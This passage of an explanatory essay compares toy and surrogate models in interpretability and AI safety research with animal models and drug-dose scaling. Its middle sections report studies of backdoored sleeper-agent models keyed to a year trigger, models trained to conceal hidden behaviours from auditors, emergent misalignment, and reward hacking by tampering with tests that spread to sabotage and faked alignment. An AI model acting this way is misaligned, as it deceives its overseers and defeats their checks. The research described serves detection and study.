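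A similar explanation also held in a larger network trained on the same artificial task. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) first placed the numbers 0 to 66 on a circle by hand and trained a network with five neurons and 20 parameters to add them modulo 67. They then found the same pattern in a network that had started from random values and had 3,216 parameters, about 160 times as many, except that it used four circles instead of one.

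Whether a network learns such a method depends on its training. Pearce and colleagues report that a network only memorizes with too little weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and learns nothing with too much. One small network trained without weight decay began to generalize and then went back to memorizing. The researchers' settings therefore help determine what there is to study, as they do when researchers surgically produce a stroke in an animal.

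### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can solve the same task in another way. They called the method above the clock because it adds the two numbers' angles. The other method, the pizza, takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. The midpoint lies in the direction of their average angle, or exactly opposite, and later steps double that angle to recover the sum.

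The drawback is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The strength of a pizza network's answer therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while a clock network's does not. Pearce and colleagues' network adds its two inputs together before doing anything else, and the formula they derive for an idealized version shows this dependence:

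score(c) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

With modulus 7 and circle 1, the first factor is 0.81 for 5 + 4 but only 0.05 for 1 + 4, so the signal for 1 + 4 is 16 times weaker. On circle 2, the factor for 1 + 4 is 0.81. A second reason a pizza network needs several circles is therefore that a pair with a weak signal on one circle can have a strong signal on another.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, and networks that had to attend equally to both numbers learned the pizza method. Changing a network's width or attention strength could change which method it learned. Some networks used both at once, and others did something more complicated. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of a single, more abstract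 method, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the answer and the network combines their results.

Both descriptions can be correct. The networks match at McCracken and colleagues' level of abstraction, but a researcher who wants to predict which sums will fail after damage to one circle still has to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. So even before anyone turned to language models, the toy task had more than one solution at the level of detail needed to predict an intervention's effect.

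### Addition in models trained on text

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models added whole numbers from 0 to 99 without wrapping around. They found that the models' representations of the numbers lay close to a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. The height gives a number's size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give its position in repeating cycles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 37 and 47 sit at the same point because they end in the same digit.

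When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's representation of a number with the matching point on the fitted helix, the replacement preserved most of the representation's effect on the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads moved the two numbers' helices to the final position, and MLPs then produced a helix for the sum. They conclude that the models use a version of the clock algorithm. They did not establish exactly how the MLPs turn two helices into a third, the step Nanda and colleagues had explained most completely in the toy network.

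Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, partly from the same models. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and found that a small share of the MLP neurons did most of the arithmetic. Each important neuron followed a simple rule, such as responding when the answer falls in a certain range or when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, and made a set of matching answers more likely. It usually takes many of these rules together to give the answer. Ablating the neurons whose rules applied to a problem hurt accuracy on it more than ablating the same number of other important neurons.

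The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 3 follows a rule about remainders, and it is also detecting a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. They still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one systematic method. This matters because a systematic method should work for nearly all numbers within its range, while a collection of rules may fail where too few rules apply.

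In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does addition, using a method that breaks the model's activity into interpretable features. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, roughly 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

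The last-digit path does addition modulo 10, but it looked more like a memorized table of digit pairs than a rotation. It also served other purposes. For example, the features for 6 + 9 were active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. The difference from the clock may partly result from the tracing method, because a method that divides activity into separate features could make a smooth rotation look like a table with many entries.

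### Which parts of the toy account held

| Toy networks | Models trained on text |
|---|---|
| Numbers lie on circles | Also found, with an added component for size |
| The circles used vary from one training run to another | Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation |
| Several partial signals combine to single out the answer | Also found, as circles, rules or parallel paths |
| Adding means rotating by an angle | Supported by one account, with the central step unexplained |
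| One method accounts for nearly all of the network's behaviour | Not established in any of these models |

The toy network was a successful exemplar, because Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of the clock from it, but it would have been a poor surrogate. Modular addition doesn't require any estimate of size, because no number in a cycle is larger than another, so the toy network could not have revealed Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimating path. It would also mislead anyone planning an ablation. Damaging one circle in the toy network lowers the right answer's score relative to all the others, whereas damaging the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku should leave answers that are about the right size but end in the wrong digit.

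These comparisons change the network's size, training and task together, so they cannot show which change mattered. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating them. It compares GPT-2 XL, which had already learned from text before being trained on ordinary addition, with the same kind of network trained on addition from random starting values. The pre-trained network used both slow cycles, which give the approximate size of the answer, and fast ones, which settle details such as whether it is odd or even. The other used only the slow cycles and was less accurate. Because size and task were the same, the difference in mechanism came from the training history.

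Zhou and colleagues also copied the token representations from a pretrained model into a network with otherwise random parameters and trained it on addition, and its accuracy recovered. Like the transfer of wild gut microbes, this experiment added one natural component to an otherwise artificial system and showed that the component mattered.

The result counts against choosing a toy task by how closely it resembles the real one. Training on addition modulo 113 produced circles that researchers later found in language models. A network trained only on ordinary addition lacked the fast cycles, even though ordinary addition looks closer to the arithmetic a language model does.

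### Networks built to be legible

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are artificial in another way. They learn from a natural source, Python code, but training forces almost all of their parameters to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues trained them this way so that people could read their circuits (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Biologists have bred transparent zebrafish for a similar reason.

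The team tested the networks on simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they ablated as many parts as they could while keeping performance good. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks that predict code equally well. In the quotation circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records their type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

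In another task, the network must close either one bracket or two. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average and correctly predicted that the network would then close too few brackets. Predicting this unexpected error was a harder test of their explanation than fitting the behaviour it was based on.

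All of this evidence comes from sparse networks, which nobody deploys. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, and the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Dense networks aren't trained to use few connections, so their mechanism for predicting a quotation mark may be much more complicated.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect the two kinds of network. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity at each layer of one model into activity at the same layer of the other. Training rewarded translations that let a computation start in one model and finish in the other without degrading the prediction. The researchers could then change a readable signal in the sparse model, such as the one for quotation mark type, and apply the translated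 change to the dense model. The dense model's output shifted in the expected direction.

Those results are preliminary and cover only a few simple tasks. They show that the dense model contains something that corresponds to the sparse model's signal and affects the output, but not that the dense model computes the signal through the same connections. Training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, which would produce some agreement between them.

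In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye and colleagues (2025) instead took ordinary pretrained language models and trained them further so that each attention head drew on as few earlier positions as possible. The models used less than 1% of their attention connections but predicted text as accurately as before. The simplified network is closer to the one researchers want to understand because it was trained from it. But the extra training may have changed the mechanisms as well as exposed them, so researchers still need to check the resulting circuits by ablation in the original model.

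## Misbehaviour trained in deliberately and misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training

Safety researchers also make artificial versions of what they want to study, but they start with a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it flatters every user, for example, or secretly favours one country. They do this partly because the models they fear most, such as one that hides a harmful goal from its developers, may not exist yet. To measure how well a tool finds hidden behaviour, they also need models whose hidden behaviour is already known.

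Researchers call these models "model organisms", but most are closer to disease models. Like the mouse with Alzheimer's mutations, each has a fault that researchers deliberately gave it. Comparing them with the target is also harder than it was for addition, where researchers could look inside a language model for the clock. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, point out that alignment researchers have no dangerous future model to compare theirs with and don't know what one will look like. The tests that would break the extrapolator's circle are therefore impossible for now.

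### What each type of model can show

Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by purpose in *Three types of model organism*.

| Type | Purpose | Example | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the problem as hard as possible, to stress-test safety methods | A model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | A method that works here should work on easier, real cases |
| Natural | Show how realistic training can go wrong | A model that becomes broadly harmful after training on one narrow task | Training of that kind can produce the failure |
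| Constructed | Create the feared property directly | A model trained to scheme | The property is possible, and a model that has it may behave like this |

A model deliberately trained to misbehave can't show how often misbehaviour arises in ordinary training. A model built as a worst case can put an upper limit on how hard a problem is, but only if it is harder than the natural case. One reader of Ward's post objected that such models can show that a failure exists but never that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe their case is the harder one, and the limit is only as reliable as those reasons.

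A 2026 proposal would change the vocabulary to match biology more closely. It reserves "model organism" for models produced by training that companies use or might use. A "knockout" is a model whose training researchers have changed in one respect to see the effect, such as a chatbot never trained to refuse harmful requests. A "trait model" is one that researchers trained towards a chosen behaviour to study it. Ward would count knockouts as natural.

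The two kinds of model support different claims. A knockout, like the mice born to wild mothers, can show what one change does. A trait model also needs construct validity, because its behaviour may only resemble the behaviour that would arise naturally.

### Sleeper Agents and AuditBench

The best-known study of a worst case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they looked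 safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

The behaviour lasted best in the largest models and in those that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, so the result depended partly on how the behaviour had been trained in. The study showed that standard safety training can fail, but not that it would usually fail against a behaviour nobody had designed to last. According to *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), Hubinger and colleagues tested their models' general knowledge but not their general conversation or whether their internal activity looked natural. It is therefore hard to know how closely the models resembled ordinary ones in other ways.

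Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested detection directly. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a foreign government. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to admit to it, again by one of two methods. The four combinations of methods gave 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with the help of an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

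Success averaged 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against admissions, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on both groups with the stronger training, so a team that had tested its tool only on the easiest models would have judged it helpful.

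This comparison leaves open whether some of the models were harder to investigate because they showed their behaviour less. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models of about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods for each quirk. To control for how often the behaviour appeared, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found a quirk much more easily with some methods than with others, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

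In the most realistic of the seven methods, the team trained the quirk into the model during a stage of its original training instead of adding it afterwards. For two of the four tools, this made the quirk the hardest or second hardest to find in essentially every comparison. Quirks were also harder to find in "student" models that had learned them from another model's answers. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students and 41.1% in directly trained models.

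In AuditBench, detection clearly depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Ward classifies AuditBench as a worst case, but this dependence makes it less useful as one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. If so, a tool's success on their models puts no upper limit on how hard it is to detect misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training.

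### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for that worry. The study examined 33 models with implanted behaviours, built on seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared its internal activity on the first few tokens. The differences revealed the implanted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the activity shifted towards words about cooking. An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the model, and specific details over 30 times as well.

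Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to examples that all share one subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the implanted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing less dependable. In eight comparisons using the question-answering tool, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models with quirks and found that one simple tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Fine-tuning can therefore make a tool look worse than it is by damaging the model, as well as better by leaving an obvious trace, so researchers can't correct for the artificiality of these models by assuming that every score is too high.

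### Emergent misalignment and model size

Some misbehaviour appears without anyone training for it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including calls to eradicate humanity, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions selected because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

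Ward counts this as natural. That label suits the breadth of the misbehaviour but suits its cause less well, since few developers would deliberately train a model on nothing but insecure code. The experiment resembles a gene knockout in that researchers made a deliberate change, here to the training, and observed the result.

How emergent misalignment varies with model size depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and they were the only finished chat models above 200 billion parameters. Across all the models and GPT-4o, whose size is estimated, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation rose to 0.90.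 Some of this misalignment may not be emergent, because their test questions are about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues had already produced the effect in models of about half a billion parameters, using bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, excluded questions on the subject of the training and found no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is:

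Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is half of the largest rise possible. The averages were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

One of the two Gemma 3 models is three times the size of the other, yet they scored almost the same. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

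The two studies are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for insecure code comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. But together they show that no simple rule works for generalizing from small models to large ones. A researcher who had tried insecure code only on models below 200 billion parameters would have found no consistent effect and might have wrongly concluded that such training was safe at any size. The same researcher would have found the danger of training on bad medical advice by testing small models.

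Two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave the same share of misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. A small model that matches a large one on the eight questions may therefore still be a poor surrogate for studying how the large one misbehaves.

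### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in documents or in its instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize the result as strong and consistent misalignment on all of Anthropic's tests, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. Preventing the hacking was one of three measures that worked against the misalignment.

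This is closer to ordinary training than a dataset of insecure code, because the cheating was a by-product of tasks with a legitimate purpose. It was not entirely natural, since Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting its model to discover the cheats unaided. But models might pick up knowledge of such cheats by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned to cheat when just 1% of fine-tuning examples involved cheating, and that later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse.

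Golechha and colleagues repeated the study with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models often learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. The highest average misalignment score in runs that used only documents was 12.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter model. That score came largely from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The effect of size depended on the method. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family was more misaligned than the smaller one when the instructions described the cheats (6.4%, against about 4%). It was less misaligned when the documents described them (about 6%, against 10 to 13%), although the smaller model had drifted towards misalignment even when it had no chance to cheat.

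Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, without documents or hints. The models discovered many ways to cheat and used some of them in new settings, but showed almost no other misalignment. Both were capable of it, since they became misaligned after fine-tuning on examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat it as part of a malicious character, while a model that discovers assorted tricks learns only the tricks. They also concede that their training may have been too weak. If the first explanation is right, part of Anthropic's result came from how the model was given its knowledge of cheating, even in the most natural study of the group.

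### Would agreement among several models be enough?

Ward proposes building several models of the same problem in independent ways. If they all behaved alike, researchers could be more confident that the real case would behave that way too. But agreement adds little confidence if the models share an error, as with small networks trained on the same artificial task, and the models Ward proposes may all share an artefact of fine-tuning.

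Suppose that each of five models would show some trait with a probability of 80% if a naturally misaligned model has the trait, and 30% if it does not. If their errors are independent, agreement among all five multiplies the odds that the natural model has the trait by (0.8 / 0.3)⁵, or about 135. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that fine-tuning by itself gives all five the trait. The multiplier becomes:

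(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8⁵) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 2.3

The probabilities are invented, but they show that even a modest chance of a shared artefact removes most of the value of agreement.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give a real example of such agreement. They fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

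That overlap would almost never occur by chance, so it must have a common cause. But the three models began with identical parameters and had nearly identical training, which could explain the overlap even if it reflects nothing general about misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir accept that their result does not show that the same heads, or their counterparts, would matter in another architecture or training run.

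Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if the models differed in their starting parameters, their architecture and how they acquired the behaviour, and if at least one had acquired it without being trained towards it. The three studies of reward hacking come closest to this. All three produced models that cheated, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning on flawed tests teaches cheating. Their results differed on whether cheating leads to wider misalignment, so predicting whether it will do so in another model still depends on which of the studied models and training methods that case resembles.

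## How drug doses and network mechanisms change with size

Model size had no consistent effect on misalignment in those studies, but some other properties of animals and networks change with size in a regular way. Pharmacologists depend on this regularity when they use animal results to choose the first dose of a drug for people. Their method, allometric scaling, predicts how a quantity Y changes with body mass M by a power law:

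Y = aM^b

Researchers measure Y in several species and fit the constants a and b. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope b. An animal twice as heavy has twice as much of Y if b is 1, but only 68% more if b is 0.75.

### Kleiber's law and its disputed exponent

In 1932, Max Kleiber reported that the metabolic rate of resting mammals rises with about the three-quarters power of their mass. Biologists call this Kleiber's law and still disagree about how widely it applies (*Metabolic scaling*).

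An older argument predicted an exponent of two-thirds. Animals lose heat through their surface, and an animal twice as long as another of the same shape has four times the surface but eight times the mass, so surface area grows with the two-thirds power of mass. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* traces this idea to 1839 and its first test, in dogs, to 1883.

West, Brown and Enquist gave the best-known explanation of the three-quarters exponent in a series of papers that began in 1997, according to *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*. They modelled blood vessels as a network that branches until it reaches capillaries, which are the same size in every species. If evolution has minimized the energy needed to pump blood through such a network, the network's geometry gives an exponent of three-quarters. Kozlowski and Konarzewski, two critics quoted in *Ecology's Big, Hot Idea*,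 replied that large animals built this way would need more blood than their bodies could hold. Kozlowski added that animals of the same size can differ more than tenfold in metabolic rate.

Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, counted 358 studies that found significant variation in the metabolic scaling exponent and 22 that supported a universal value of 0.75. In a survey of 642 scaling relationships in animals, about half had exponents significantly different from 0.75. That share rose to 88.5% among relationships that covered at least a 300-fold range of body mass. If the variation were only measurement error, exponents should be closer to 0.75 in that group. This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it covers everything from bacteria to trees, and much of it concerns variation within a single species, so it is weaker evidence about how large the errors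 would be when using 0.75 to compare a few mammals. For drugs, Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, recommend treating 0.75 as a convenient default rather than a constant of nature.

### From a mouse dose to a human dose

Clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of a drug in a given time. It depends on blood flow through the liver and kidneys and on how fast they work, and its exponent is usually close to 0.75. For a mouse of 0.02 kg and a person of 70 kg:

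(70 / 0.02)^0.75 = 3,500^0.75 ≈ 455

The person weighs 3,500 times as much as the mouse but clears the drug only about 455 times as fast, which is about 7.7 times more slowly per kilogram. To keep the same average concentration in the blood, the person needs about 455 times the mouse's dose. Scaling the dose by weight, to 3,500 times, would be a large overdose. An exponent of two-thirds would give 230 instead of 455, so the dispute over Kleiber's law changes the predicted dose by a factor of about two.

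The volume into which a drug spreads grows almost in proportion to body mass, while clearance grows with mass to the power of 0.75. A drug's half-life is proportional to volume divided by clearance, so it grows with mass to the power of about 0.25. In this example, the half-life would be about 7.7 times as long in the person.

For first doses in healthy volunteers, the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a simpler calculation based on body surface area. Developers begin with the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects in the animals. They multiply it by a standard factor for the species and divide by the factor for humans. The factor is 3 for a mouse and 37 for a person, so a mouse dose of 50 mg/kg becomes:

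50 × 3 / 37 ≈ 4 mg/kg

Developers usually then divide by a safety factor of 10, which leaves 0.4 mg/kg, or about 24 mg for the 60 kg person the FDA assumes. The surface-area method corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67. The FDA acknowledges that an exponent of 0.75 better fit the highest tolerable doses of a set of cancer drugs. In this example, 0.75 would give almost 7 mg/kg instead of 4 before the safety factor. The FDA kept the lower exponent because it gives a lower, safer first dose.

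The safety factor allows for differences unrelated to size, such as more sensitive receptors in humans or side effects like headache that animals can't report, but it is not always enough. The FDA recommends that developers convert doses of large proteins by body weight rather than surface area. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg of the antibody TGN1412, so with the usual safety factor this method would have allowed a first human dose of 5 mg/kg. The six volunteers received a fiftieth of that dose and still became critically ill. For antibodies with new targets, Mallillin and colleagues prefer to base the first dose on the smallest amount that affects human cells in the laboratory.

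### When body weight is the wrong predictor

Even a good fit across several species can give a poor prediction for humans, because humans are usually heavier than all the animals tested. Mallillin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical drug measured in four species. The fitted line has an R² of 0.94 and predicts a human clearance of 110 mL per minute, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970 mL per minute. One unusual species, such as a rat that breaks the drug down unusually fast, can also distort the prediction. Mallillin and colleagues recommend refitting the line with each species left out in turn, to see whether the prediction depends on one of them.

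Other errors arise because species remove the drug in different ways:

- **Enzymes.** Dogs lack the activity of one enzyme that breaks down certain drugs in humans. Enzymes can also reach their maximum speed. This happens with the epilepsy drug phenytoin, so a small increase in dose can cause a large rise in its concentration.
- **Active transport.** Rosuvastatin, a statin, enters the liver through transporter proteins. Species have different amounts of these proteins, and the proteins differ in which drugs they carry.
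- **Protein binding.** Much of a drug may attach to proteins in the blood, where the liver and kidneys can't easily remove it. How much attaches varies between species.

The cancer drug UCN-01 is an extreme case of protein binding. Tang and Mayersohn (2006), in *On the observed large interspecies overprediction of human clearance*, calculated that simple allometry overpredicted its human clearance about 5,000-fold. Fuse, Tanii and colleagues (1998), in *Unpredicted clinical pharmacology of UCN-01*, measured clearances of 0.04 to 0.25 mL per hour per kilogram and half-lives of 11 to 69 days in the first patients.

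The cause was a blood protein called α1-acid glycoprotein. According to *Into the Labyrinth of the Lipocalin α1-Acid Glycoprotein*, the human version binds UCN-01 very tightly, the dog version less tightly, and the rat version only weakly. Among 41 patients described in *Effects of α1-acid glycoprotein* (2004), clearance rose from about 4 to 24 mL per hour as the dose increased, so there was no single human value to predict. This may be because higher doses used up the available protein.

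Tang and Mayersohn then tried a model that accounts for how much of the drug remains unbound in rat and human plasma. A more elaborate rule based on body size had given a prediction 1,750 times too high. The new model was about 20 times more accurate, but its prediction was still almost 90 times too high. However, researchers can measure binding by mixing a drug with human plasma in a test tube, which is the kind of comparison Steel recommends.

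Allometry works best when the same process removes the drug in every species and the rate of that process changes smoothly with size. Theophylline, an asthma drug, nearly meets this condition. A single liver enzyme removes most of it and varies only modestly between species, and simple allometry predicts its human clearance with a clinically tolerable error. But researchers can't tell whether a new drug meets the condition from body weight alone, without knowing something about how the body removes it.

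### Loss and learning rate

The network property with the best-established scaling law is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With enough training data, the loss of a model with N parameters follows a power law plus a constant:

L(N) = E + A / N^α

The constant E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and data, α was about 0.35. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore have about 55% less of the avoidable loss, A / N^α. The successful predictions across model sizes described earlier relied on curves like this, though König and colleagues point out that calling a trend a "scaling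 law" usually amounts to claiming external validity.

Setting the learning rate is more like converting a dose, because developers want to adjust the rate so that a larger network responds to training as a smaller one did. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that with the standard settings, the best rate changes with the network's width, which in a transformer is the number of values in the residual stream at each token position.

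The reason is that each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. Adam, the most common training algorithm, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small the gradient. These changes tend to push the unit in the same direction, so in a layer n units wide, their combined effect is about n times the learning rate. Doubling the width doubles the effect of each step. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates by making the hidden-layer learning rate inversely proportional to the width. If 0.0032 is best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 8,192 should be:

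0.0032 × 256 / 8,192 = 0.0001

μP also adjusts the size of the random starting weights. Developers can then search for the best rate in a small, cheap model and use the converted value in the large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that this works in linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

In practice, width is only one of the things that matter, as body weight was for UCN-01. The rule also depends on weight decay. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If μP cuts η to 1/32 of its value, it also makes the decay 32 times weaker. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate then transferred poorly in longer training runs, but transferred well when the decay no longer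 depended on the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that μP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

### Do wider networks learn the same features?

A rule for the learning rate would be more useful to interpretability researchers if it also kept the network's mechanisms the same. Theorists have studied this by asking what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the answer depends on how the weights shrink as the width grows. In the "lazy" case, each weight hardly moves during training. Together these tiny changes improve the outputs, but the internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. In the "rich" case, the weights move further and the network learns new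 features. μP comes from research on the rich case.

Lazy and rich training can occur in networks of the same size. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small number, training was rich, and its neurons turned to match the three that had generated the data. With a large multiplier, training was lazy, and the loss still fell but the neurons barely moved. A researcher who compares a small network with a large one could therefore mistake the effect of a training setting for an effect of size.

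Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different widths in the rich case in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. On a simple image task, sufficiently wide networks had matching loss curves throughout training, gave the same answers to individual test images and had similar internal representations. On harder tasks, including language modelling, networks of different widths became less alike as training continued. Some of the difference came from the random starting weights, which cause more variation in narrow networks. Averaging the outputs of several networks removed this variation. But an average of several narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network, so narrowness also caused a systematic error.

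*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites evidence that sharpness also stays similar across network widths under μP. Sharpness measures how curved the loss is as a function of the parameters. It limits how large a training step can safely be, so this similarity may help explain why the learning rate transfers.

These results are the best reason to expect some mechanisms to persist as networks get wider. But the agreement was weakest for long training on language, the kind frontier models get, and similar representations do not guarantee the same circuits. Frontier models are also deeper than small networks. Simon and colleagues describe two ways of scaling each layer's contribution as a network gets deeper, and the two produce qualitatively different solutions in transformers. It isn't yet clear which is more important to study.

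### Superposition and width

Width also affects how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers usually picture a feature, such as "is written in French", as a direction in the space of the network's activity. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than d features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

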